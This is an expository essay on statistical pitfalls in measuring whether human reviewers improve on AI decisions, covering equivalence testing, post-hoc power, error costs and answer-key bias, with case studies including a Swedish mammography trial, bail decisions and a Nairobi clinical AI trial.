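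van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, did test the AI alone, but only against unaided readers. Eighteen radiologists judged 240 women's breast scans, and the analysis allowed for the fact that each woman contributed two breasts. The AUC was 0.833 for unaided radiologists, 0.840 for the AI and 0.863 for radiologists with the AI. This looks like complementarity. However, the AI's standard error was 0.034, about twice that of the radiologists' average, because averaging 18 people smooths out individual quirks and a single system has nothing to average. A lead of 0.023 over a score that uncertain is weak evidence, even if the shared scans make the difference somewhat more precise than the two scores.

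### One set of questions, two verdicts

Xu and colleagues analysed the same routing experiment in two ways and got different results. Both analyses used the 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident, each answered by three people. The first had a row for each person's answer, 366 in all, and the second had one row per question, with the majority vote. Routing beat the AI alone in the first analysis (p < 0.001), whether or not the people had help, but the second showed no significant differences.

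The repeated rows could explain part of the problem, but not all of it. The AI gave one final answer to each question, so the first analysis had to compare its 122 answers with 366 human ones. Counting each AI answer three times as independent evidence would make the standard errors too small, by a factor of up to √3. But repeating rows does not change the estimated effect, and the estimates also look wrong.

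The next table compares the model's odds ratios with those calculated from the published accuracies, all relative to people alone. "Routing" here uses unassisted people and a single threshold on the AI's confidence, the rule that best fits the majority-vote estimates.

| Unit of analysis | Arrangement | Accuracy | Odds ratio from accuracies | Odds ratio from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (people: 35.2%) | AI alone | 37.7% | 1.11 | 1.31 |
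| Majority vote (people: 35.2%) | Routing | 40.2% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Individual answers (people: 28.4%) | AI alone | 37.7% | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Individual answers (people: 28.4%) | Routing | 39.1% | 1.62 | 2.69 |

In three of the four rows, the mixed-effects model's log odds ratio is 2 to 2.6 times the raw one, which is normal for this kind of model. The exception is the AI alone in the individual analysis. The AI scored nine points higher than individual people, but the model estimates practically no difference between them. Routing therefore appears to beat the AI by a large margin, with an odds ratio of 2.62, although their accuracies differ by only 1.4 points.

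That 1.4-point gap is five rows out of 366. Even if all 366 rows were independent and routing had never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06. No paired test of those rows could produce p < 0.001. The gain in the majority-vote analysis was larger, at 2.5 points (three questions), and was not significant.

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The individual model included a random intercept for each participant, and the AI is not a participant, so the way the researchers coded its rows may have distorted the estimate. They may also have used a different routing rule in that model. One of their rules took the more confident side's answer. They report that this rule did best on individual answers, but they do not give its accuracy on these questions. A better rule could explain a larger gain over the AI, but not the finding that the AI was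 no better than people who scored nine points lower.

The p < 0.001 should therefore not count as evidence that routing beat the AI. The majority-vote result is more credible because its estimates match the scores and each question counts once. An organisation that plans to rely on single reviewers would still want an analysis of individual answers. That analysis would need to treat the three answers to a question as one cluster and the AI's answer as a single observation, and it would still include only 122 questions.

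## What a finding of no significant difference can show

When a study finds no significant difference between a team and the AI alone, a p-value above 0.05 means that the data would not be surprising if the two were equally accurate. Studies too small to detect a difference usually produce the same result, so it does not support any of the three claims readers use it for: that the team is no better than the AI, that it is no worse, or that the two are equally good.

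Researchers often wrongly treat a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles make this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it.

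### Three claims and three intervals

No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends asking instead whether any difference is too small to matter. The largest difference judged that small is called the *margin*, and researchers should set it before they see the data.

Suppose the margin is 2 points. "No better" then means the team's score is less than 2 points above the AI's, and "no worse" means it is less than 2 points below. "Equal" means both. The table applies these definitions to three invented 95% intervals for the team's score minus the AI's.

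| Interval for the difference | p-value | No better (upper limit below 2) | No worse (lower limit above −2) | Equal (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 points | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −8 to 10 points | 0.83 | No | No | No |
| −0.5 to 6 points | 0.10 | No | Yes | No |

All three intervals include zero, so none of the differences is significant. The p-value of 0.83 is not good evidence that the team and the AI are equal, because that study is compatible with a loss of 8 points or a gain of 10. In the last row, the newspaper could keep its reviewers with little fear that they lower accuracy, but it could not conclude that they don't improve it, because they might be adding 6 points.

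Which claim matters depends on the decision. A newspaper that wants to stop reviewing the AI's verdicts needs evidence that the team is no better than the AI alone, while one that has to keep its reviewers for legal reasons needs evidence that the team is no worse.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. An interval from 0.3 to 1.5 points excludes zero but lies entirely within the margin.

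### Testing for equivalence and non-inferiority

*Equivalence testing* checks whether the data rule out every difference as large as the margin. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. For example, in the routing experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the best rules got four more questions right out of 952 than the AI alone. If routing changed whether the answer was right on 3% of the questions, the paired standard error of the gain would be 0.56 percentage points.

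1. Fix the margin, here 2 points in either direction.
2. Test whether routing could be worse than the AI by 2 points or more. The observed gain of 0.42 points is 2.42 points above that limit, or 4.3 standard errors, so p is below 0.0001.
3. Test whether routing could be better by 2 points or more. The observed gain is 1.58 points below that limit, or 2.8 standard errors, so p is about 0.002.
4. Conclude that the two are equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05.

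Both p-values are below 0.05, so the result is good evidence that routing changed accuracy by less than 2 points. This conclusion does not depend much on the assumed 3%. The rules sent at most about 7% of the questions to people, and both p-values would still be below 0.05 even if all of those answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. However, Xu and colleagues did not set a margin in advance, so this is an illustration and not a confirmatory test.

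A 90% confidence interval leads to the same decision, because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end. Here the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.3 points, which is inside the margin.

*Non-inferiority testing* uses only the second step, because it tests only whether the new arrangement is worse by the margin or more. Drug regulators are stricter about the chance of error. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses 95% intervals for both kinds of test, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority to 2.5%.

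The agency also warns that a badly run trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are. Carelessness is therefore more dangerous in an equivalence test, where it can produce a false finding of equivalence, than in a search for a difference, where it mostly hides real effects. Studies of human review are especially exposed to this problem because reviewers who click "accept" on every case give the team exactly the AI's score. A study with bored participants could find near-perfect equivalence. Researchers could guard against this by planting some errors that attentive reviewers are known to catch.

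### Power and the gain of 0.4 points

Xu and colleagues describe their study as underpowered to detect the gain of 0.4 points and put its "post-hoc power" at 5.4%. Post-hoc power is the chance of a significant result if the true difference equaled the observed one. For a given test, it can be calculated from the p-value alone, so it adds no new information.

| p-value | Post-hoc power |
|---|---|
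| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.45 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 5.4% |

Post-hoc power is the chance that a repeat of the study would find a significant difference if the true difference equalled the observed one. When p = 0.05, the observed difference is on the border of significance, and a repeat is equally likely to land on either side, so post-hoc power is about 50%. It is lower for every non-significant result. Saying that a study had low power to detect the difference it observed therefore adds nothing to saying that the difference was not significant.

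The post-hoc power of 5.4% also seems to come from a test that treats the two scores as separate samples, since that test gives p = 0.85. A paired test would give a p-value of about 0.45 and post-hoc power of about 12% if 3% of answers changed.

Power is useful when researchers calculate it before the study, for a difference they would care about. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 ensure that four studies in five get that far. If D is the share of cases that change between right and wrong, d is the true difference and n is the number of cases, the paired standard error is about √(D/n). The number of cases needed is therefore

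n ≈ 7.85 × D / d².

With D at 3% and d at 0.4 points, this gives about 15,000 cases, more than 15 times as many as Xu and colleagues had. Detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 2,400 cases, and a gain of 1.6 points about 920. If 3% of the answers changed, the study therefore had a good chance of detecting a gain like the 1.6 points in the Google DeepMind experiment. If 6% changed, it would have needed twice as many cases for the same chance.

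Xu and colleagues calculated power in advance. Using the effect size from the Google DeepMind experiment, they found they needed 1,500 questions for 90% power. They collected more than that, but only 952 remained for the test after they excluded the easiest source and set the thresholds. The effect size they planned for was probably also too large, because Jain and colleagues had tuned their threshold on the test data.

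Planning from a published significant result is risky because small studies reach significance only when they overestimate the effect. If routing's true gain were 0.4 points, the gain measured in a study of 952 questions with 3% of answers changed would have to be at least 1.1 points to be significant. Any significant estimate would therefore be nearly three times the true gain or more.

### A lead of two answers

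Xu and colleagues also report that people who saw the AI's two most likely answers were right 38.3% of the time on the 122 least certain test questions, "surpassing AI alone" at 37.7%. The people gave three answers to each question, and 140 of the 366 were right. Counting the AI's answer to each question three times gives it 138 right answers, two fewer than the people.

In the published breakdown, people got 56 answers right where the AI was wrong and 54 wrong where the AI was right, a net lead of two answers. Even if all 366 answers were independent, McNemar's test would give p = 0.85.

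By majority vote, the assisted people got 47 questions right and the AI got 46. The people corrected 17 of the AI's errors and introduced 16 new ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 10 points, which matches the least informative row in the table of invented intervals. The data do not support the claim that people with help surpassed the AI, or that the two were equal, since either could be ahead by several points.

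The evidence that AI help made people more accurate, by about 10 points, is better than the evidence that people with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone. Their gain over unaided people was clear, and they also scored slightly higher than the AI, so a reader could easily take both differences as established.

### Comparing significance levels

Studies of human-AI teams often report that the team was significantly better than people but not significantly different from the AI. As with the two drugs tested against a placebo, this contrast does not show that the AI is better than people. Gelman and Stern (2006) point out in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant* that a large change in significance can accompany a small change in the underlying quantities.

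Suppose people score 78%, the AI 81% and the team 84%, and each difference has a standard error of 2.4 points. The team's 6-point lead over people is significant (p = 0.012), but its 3-point lead over the AI is not (p = 0.21). The AI's lead over people is also 3 points, with the same p-value, so the study does not establish that the AI is better than people either.

The algebra shows what is missing. The difference between the two comparisons is

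(T − H) − (T − A) = A − H.

The team's score cancels out, which leaves only the AI's lead over people to test.

Xu and colleagues make a similar inference. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong (p = 0.213). They take this as a sign that people relied on the AI too much. But the two gains differ by 12.1 points, and if they are treated as independent, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 7 points for that difference. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 26 points (p = 0.09), so the evidence that seeing the answers helped more when the AI was right is only suggestive.

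On questions the AI got wrong, people were slightly more accurate with help than without it, so even a significant difference would not have shown that help made them worse. How often they adopted a suggestion on those questions is stronger evidence of over-reliance.

The missing analysis is a test of the *interaction*, which is how much an effect differs between two groups. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* describes the same omission in experiments on mice.

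### Choosing a margin

A margin of 2 points is easy to write down and hard to justify without knowing what an error costs. If review costs money and errors cost money, the newspaper can calculate the margin:

margin = cost of reviewing one case / cost of one error.

If reviewing a claim costs $2 and a wrong verdict costs $100, review breaks even when it prevents one error in every 50 claims, a gain of 2 percentage points. If a wrong verdict can lead to a lawsuit and costs $10,000 on average, the break-even gain falls to 0.02 points, or one error in every 5,000 claims. If review changes 3% of verdicts, the newspaper would need about 6 million claims to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain is below 0.02 points, even if the true gain were zero.

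Researchers who cannot collect that much data may choose a margin because their study can meet it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, uses a margin of 2 points for this reason. Each accuracy score has a 95% interval of about one point on either side, and the paper concludes that 2 points is the smallest margin a paired comparison can show. This repeats the mistake of adding the arms of two separate intervals. With 2,000 items and two methods that are each 95% accurate, the interval for the difference extends at most 1.4 points on either side, and only 0.8 points if 3% of the results change from one method to the other, so a smaller margin would have been feasible. The paper advises users to choose a smaller margin if a wrong action is much worse for them than a review.

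The European Medicines Agency rejects setting an arbitrary margin just because it is achievable. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, the agency wants researchers to say so.

Experts disagree more about whether savings should widen the margin. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace the people who label research data. The test subtracts an allowance from the score the model has to beat, and the paper recommends a larger allowance when the model saves a lot of money and labour. The size of the allowance can decide the outcome, since every model failed on all but one dataset when it was below 0.05. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency does not let researchers planning a drug trial use an assumed advantage, such as convenience, to justify a wider margin. They have to demonstrate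 the advantage first, and regulators then weigh it against any loss of benefit.

A newspaper that pays for both its reviewers and its mistakes can reasonably include the savings in the margin. The agency's approach is safer when a hospital would save the money but the errors would harm its patients.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to present results without assuming how long an error takes to fix. He divides the time a tool saves by the extra errors it lets through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks is worthwhile only if fixing an error takes less than 600 minutes. Readers can compare that figure with how long their own errors take to fix, but they also need to know how uncertain it is. If the interval for the extra errors ran from one to five per 100 tasks, the break-even time would run from 360 to 1,800 minutes.

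When review exists to prevent rare harms, average accuracy is the wrong measure, because it counts a fatal error the same as a trivial one. The margin should apply to the harm itself. Lijo's model shows how much evidence this can take. In his example, a checker needs 5 minutes on average to find an error, fixing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is then no longer worthwhile if the AI's error rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

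To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given level, an organisation needs a run of error-free drafts whose length is about 3 divided by that level. In the example, that means 352 checked drafts. If a missed error lost the organisation 60,000 minutes instead of 600, it would need about 36,000. The threshold depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people search for errors, but the number of drafts needed to show that the error rate is below a given level does not. An organisation that has seen no serious errors in 500 cases therefore has little evidence about a harm that occurs once in 5,000.

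### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest recent non-inferiority test involving AI concerns such a rare harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them look for cancer.

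The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate 20% or more above that of standard screening.

The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18 (p = 0.41). The upper limit is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The p-value alone could not have shown this, because a much smaller trial could have produced the same p-value with an upper limit far above the margin.

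The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, since the confidence interval includes 1. It also does not show that the two kinds of screening are equivalent, since the AI group's true rate could be as much as 35% lower. The trial only narrowly showed non-inferiority. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. With more than 100,000 women, the trial could only just rule out a 20% increase, or about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

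Specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups, with intervals from 98.4% to 98.6% (p = 0.88). This is strong evidence of equivalence, because any difference is probably smaller than about 0.15 points. Sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8% (p = 0.031), even though the two groups' intervals overlap by almost two points.

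These results are good evidence for replacing standard double reading with AI-supported reading. They cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because at least one radiologist read every scan in both groups. The radiologists may have caught cancers that the AI would have missed, or dismissed some that it had correctly flagged. A hospital that wanted to let the AI clear low-risk scans alone would need a trial that directly compared this with AI-supported reading and set a margin for missed cancers.

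## How study design changes the answer

Researchers who test whether people improve on an AI must choose the cases, the AI, the reviewers, the scoring method and the source of the right answers. Each choice can move the result by several points, often more than the difference they want to measure. Two competent studies of the same reviewers and AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

### Which cases go into the test

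The diseases that screening looks for are rare, so researchers often add positive cases to the test set. Suppose a hospital compares an AI that reads screening scans alone with radiologists who review the AI's answers, and the radiologists find more cancers but also raise more false alarms.

| | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 80% | 88% |
| Healthy scans cleared | 92% | 88% |
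| Accuracy if half the scans show cancer | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy if 1% of the scans show cancer | 91.9% | 88.0% |

The team does better than the AI on the enriched set because half the scans show cancer, and worse in the clinic because 99 scans in 100 are healthy. If the radiologists instead missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the AI, enrichment would make them look worse. Many radiology studies avoid this problem by reporting the AUC, which does not depend on the share of positive cases. The example assumes that the radiologists behave the same in both settings, but they may be less willing to flag a scan when only one in a hundred shows cancer.

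Choosing cases because the AI gets them wrong favours the team. The newsroom reviewer who overrode 30% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 5% of its right ones improves on any AI that is less than 86% accurate. On a test set where half of the AI's verdicts are wrong, this reviewer raises accuracy from 50% to 62.5%. In daily use with an AI that is 95% accurate, overriding at the same rates lowers accuracy. A test set on which the AI is almost perfect works against the team, because reviewers have almost nothing to correct. Test sets of AI failures can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but they can't show whether review helps overall.

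Language models add a complication because their answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It gets about 200 wrong in one run, and researchers give those 200 to reviewers. If they use the original answers as the baseline, the AI alone scores 0%. If they run the model again, it scores about 80% on the same questions.

### Which AI sets the baseline

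An old model or a careless prompt lowers the AI's score and makes the team look better by comparison. Researchers can also bias the comparison against the team by refining a prompt for the AI alone while leaving reviewers to write their own. A suitable baseline is the system the organisation would use without reviewers, including any voting over repeated runs. The choice of model matters a lot, as the routing results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed.

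Another bias arises when researchers compare the team with whichever member scored higher in the same study. Chance raises some scores and lowers others, and picking the higher of two scores tends to pick one that chance has raised. If the two members are equally accurate and their scores are independent with the same standard error, the higher score exceeds the true value by an average of

standard error / √π, or about 0.56 standard errors.

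If both members are truly 75% accurate and each score has a standard error of 2 points (about 470 cases), the higher score averages 76.1%. A team that is also 75% accurate will therefore score 1.1 points below the higher-scoring member on average. With 100 cases, this gap grows to 2.4 points. The bias almost disappears when one member is clearly stronger. With a true gap of 5 points between the members and the same 2-point standard errors, the bias is less than 0.1 points. It is also smaller when both members answer the same cases.

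Researchers can avoid this bias by using earlier data to decide which member is stronger. They can also test the team against each member separately and report complementarity only if the team beats both.

The same arithmetic favours the team when researchers try several ways of helping people and report the best. If nine forms of help are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be, on average, 3 points above the true value. The form of help that scores highest therefore needs a second test on new people and new cases.

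### What each error costs

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, and that a missed cancer costs $20,000 and a false alarm costs $100.

| | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | 12 |
| False alarms | 792 | 1,188 |
| All errors | 812 | 1,200 |
| Cost of errors | $479,200 | $358,800 |

The AI makes a third fewer errors than the team, but its errors cost a third more in total. The team raises 396 more false alarms than the AI and finds eight more cancers, so its errors cost less if a missed cancer costs more than about 50 times as much as a false alarm. The team's errors cost $12 less per scan, so the AI alone is cheaper overall if the radiologists' time costs more than $12 per scan.

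Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, express this trade-off as

risk = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives,

where ℓ is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. In the hospital, the team has the lower risk if ℓ is below about 0.02. People often disagree about ℓ, so Ben-Michael and colleagues test every value. The result is a range of ℓ in which the data favour one arrangement, a range in which they favour the other, and a range in which they can't settle the matter. Readers can then apply their own view of the costs.

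The time a decision takes also matters. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, every form of AI help made raters slower, and showing only search results slowed them most. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that researchers aim for "efficient complementarity", because a gain that requires constant monitoring or long deliberation may simply shift work to the user.

### Who supplies the right answers

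Many experiments use human judgments as the correct answers. For each of their 1,918 sentences, Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking. If each rater was right 90% of the time and they made mistakes independently, the majority would still be wrong on 2.8% of the sentences, or about 54. That is more than the 30 sentences by which routing beat the AI alone. Jain and colleagues checked some of the answers by hand and found them very accurate, so the real error rate may be lower.

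Mistakes in the answer key do limited damage if they are random. If 5% of the answers to true-or-false questions are wrong, every difference in accuracy between two arrangements shrinks by a tenth. Mistakes that the team shares with the experts who wrote the key are worse, because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose the key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 cases. The AI gives the true answer on 960 cases and the team on 940. On the 40 cases with a wrong key, the AI is right 30 times, while the team makes the same mistake as the experts 30 times. Scored against the key, the AI gets 940 and the team 960.

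Bias in an answer key written by experts favours people when the reviewers had the same training as those experts. It can favour the AI if the AI learned from the same experts' answers. The problem will grow as AI systems become more accurate than the people who write the keys, and Jain and colleagues expect it to make research on human review harder.

Researchers can judge decisions by what happens afterward instead of relying on experts, but the decision itself may prevent them from seeing the outcome. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or to require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment recommends one or the other, based mainly on the person's age and criminal history. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have committed a crime or missed court if released without a deposit.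 Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

Nobody can directly count how often a judge requires bail from people who would have caused no trouble if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. Apart from chance differences, the cases with and without the recommendation then include the same share of these people. If the judge releases two fewer of them per 100 cases when the recommendation is shown, the judge must have required unnecessary bail from two more. The trial can therefore compare the judge's accuracy with and without the algorithm.

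The AI alone is harder to score because no court followed the algorithm automatically. When the algorithm recommended release but the judge required bail, the outcome of following the algorithm is unknown. Assuming the best and then the worst outcome in these cases gives a range for the difference in performance between the algorithm and the judge.

In 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation did not change how often the judge was wrong. The algorithm alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, and it too often recommended bail for people who would have caused no trouble. This comparison gives false positives and false negatives the same weight. It also counts bail as correct for anyone who would have offended after release, even if paying bail would not have stopped them.

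### What reviewers know

Teams tend to do better when reviewers have facts that the AI lacks, such as the photograph of the house in the price-estimation experiment, though clinical histories weren't enough for the radiologists. A laboratory test that gives the doctor and the AI the same file can therefore understate what the doctor would add by examining the patient. If the AI sees only part of the medical record during a test, the result can overstate what people will add once the hospital gives the AI the full record.

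Reviewers also need to know what experimenters are asking them to do. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that an experiment can show poor judgment only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. The paper identifies 39 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

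Hullman and colleagues also found that 25 of the 39 experiments paid participants by one rule and analysed their answers by another. In their example, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. Someone who puts the chance of a delay at 40% should not book, because booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking earns 2 cents. But the flight will probably be on time, so a researcher who scores only accuracy will usually mark this sensible decision as a mistake.

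Some experimenters also told participants how accurate the AI was on general test data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was higher or lower. Participants who trusted the stated figure would seem to rely on the AI too little or too much.

This criticism weakens many claims that people over-rely on AI, because accepting advice that is 80% likely to be right can be a good decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong. The scores themselves are still valid, and Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show whether an AI changes accuracy. But reviewers in a study who have to guess the rules will probably do worse than reviewers at work who know how often problems occur and how much harm an error does.

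Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose comparing teams with an ideal reviewer who makes the best use of the available information. They also calculate how well this reviewer would do if forced to accept the AI's answer as often as the real reviewers did. The gap between the ideal reviewer's scores with and without this constraint shows how much the team loses by accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely. The rest of the team's loss comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

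In the newsroom's harder set of 1,000 claims, the AI alone scored 80% and perfect selection would have scored 90%. The calculation below for the two reviewers assumes they overrode the AI only on claims where they would have disagreed with it anyway.

| | Reviewer at 82% | Reviewer at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 140 |
| Best score with that many overrides | 90% | 86% |
| Loss from overriding too often | 0 points | 4 points |
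| Loss from overriding the wrong claims | 8 points | 8 points |

The two reviewers are equally good at choosing which verdicts to override. The second scores lower only because of overriding too often, which a simple instruction might fix.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to earlier experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have improved on that AI only slightly, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding complementarity. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test. The experimenters chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes complementarity easier to achieve. The teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible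 gain. Nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Very little came from accepting it too often, the over-reliance that Bansal and colleagues had suspected.

Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes that the ideal reviewer could have known the right answer in each case, which overstates the possible gain. The hotel-review result is especially convincing because there was little room for improvement even by this generous standard. The shortfall on the law school questions is less certain, although Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious calculation supports the same conclusions.

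### Feedback, practice and pay

Reviewers who find out the right answers can learn when to trust the AI, but few experiments provide those answers. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answers as they went along, in at least some conditions. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

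Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. When it did, the average g against the better member was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it, a difference of 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. A plausible reason is that explanations help people judge answers only after they have learned which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

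This evidence is correlational, because no study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. The results with both explanations and feedback also come from only four studies. One of these is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which accounts for more than a third of all the comparisons with feedback. Its AI was about as accurate as the participants, which could explain the good results even if participants learned nothing from the feedback. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time, but there are too few studies to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of the studies' other differences.

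In Jain and colleagues' third round of experiments, AI help became less useful as raters gained practice. The raters came from the same pool as before, and many had done similar work in the meantime. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second round. Search results and quotes no longer helped. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters (p = 0.004).

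These findings are compatible with Berger and colleagues' results. Jain and colleagues describe giving raters feedback on an opening quiz but not on their verdicts, so the raters may have got better at checking facts without learning when the AI was wrong. People who are right 74% of the time also have less to gain from an AI that is right on only 60.5% of the same sentences. The comparison between rounds can't isolate the effect of practice, because the raters chose whether to come back and the better ones may have been more likely to.

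When reviewers are skilled, AI help can add less and routing can add more, because routing uses the reviewers' own judgment. Experiments with beginners can therefore make AI advice look more useful, and people's contribution less useful, than they would be in a workplace with experienced staff.

Pay had a smaller effect. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus for accuracy. It did not significantly raise unaided raters' overall score, but it raised their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049), which suggests that some raters had not been trying their hardest on difficult sentences. Of the 370 comparisons in the meta-analysis, 141 came from experiments that paid for performance and 88 from experiments that did not. Berger and colleagues found no information about incentives for the other 141.

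### From the laboratory to the clinic

Berger and colleagues also found that all 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online experiments. A trial in and around Nairobi shows how much results can differ in ordinary work. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI system based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The system read their notes during the consultation and warned them of possible problems. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

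Doctors who graded 2,000 of the consultation records preferred those written with AI. With AI, the odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. In a laboratory experiment with written cases, researchers would have measured only these grades and reported a success.

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because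 the groups had different shares of patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of the AI on patients' health. They report that finding modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. Their estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost 4 cents per patient, so at that estimate each failure avoided would cost $8, not counting setup and maintenance.

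Better records may also exaggerate the improvement in care. Clinical officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the graders may have assessed the AI's writing as well as the officers' decisions. Officers also often did not use good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 consultations in which the system had raised its most serious alert, and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of these consultations and partly in another 57%. The experts judged that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

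In a laboratory, every participant sees the AI's answer, but people at work may not look at it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that before the trial, clinicians at the same 16 clinics used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations. Some skipped it because they felt confident about the case, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. If a tool helps only when people use it, this level of use would more than halve its average benefit. The loss could be greater if clinicians skip the tool when they are confident but wrong.

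The Nairobi trial compared clinical officers with and without AI, so it measured augmentation. It had no AI-alone group, and creating one would be difficult because the system received only what the officer typed. Without an officer, someone else would have had to examine the patient.

### A test for the newspaper

Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether its ten fact-checkers should keep reviewing an AI's verdicts. If each review costs $2 and each wrong verdict costs $100, reviewing must raise accuracy by 2 percentage points to break even. Before collecting any data, the newspaper writes down this threshold, the version of the AI and the prompt.

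It then takes a random sample of 2,000 claims from those that arrive over several months, without adding difficult claims or leaving out easy ones. If it also wants to study claims that could lead to lawsuits, it can collect more of those and analyse them separately.

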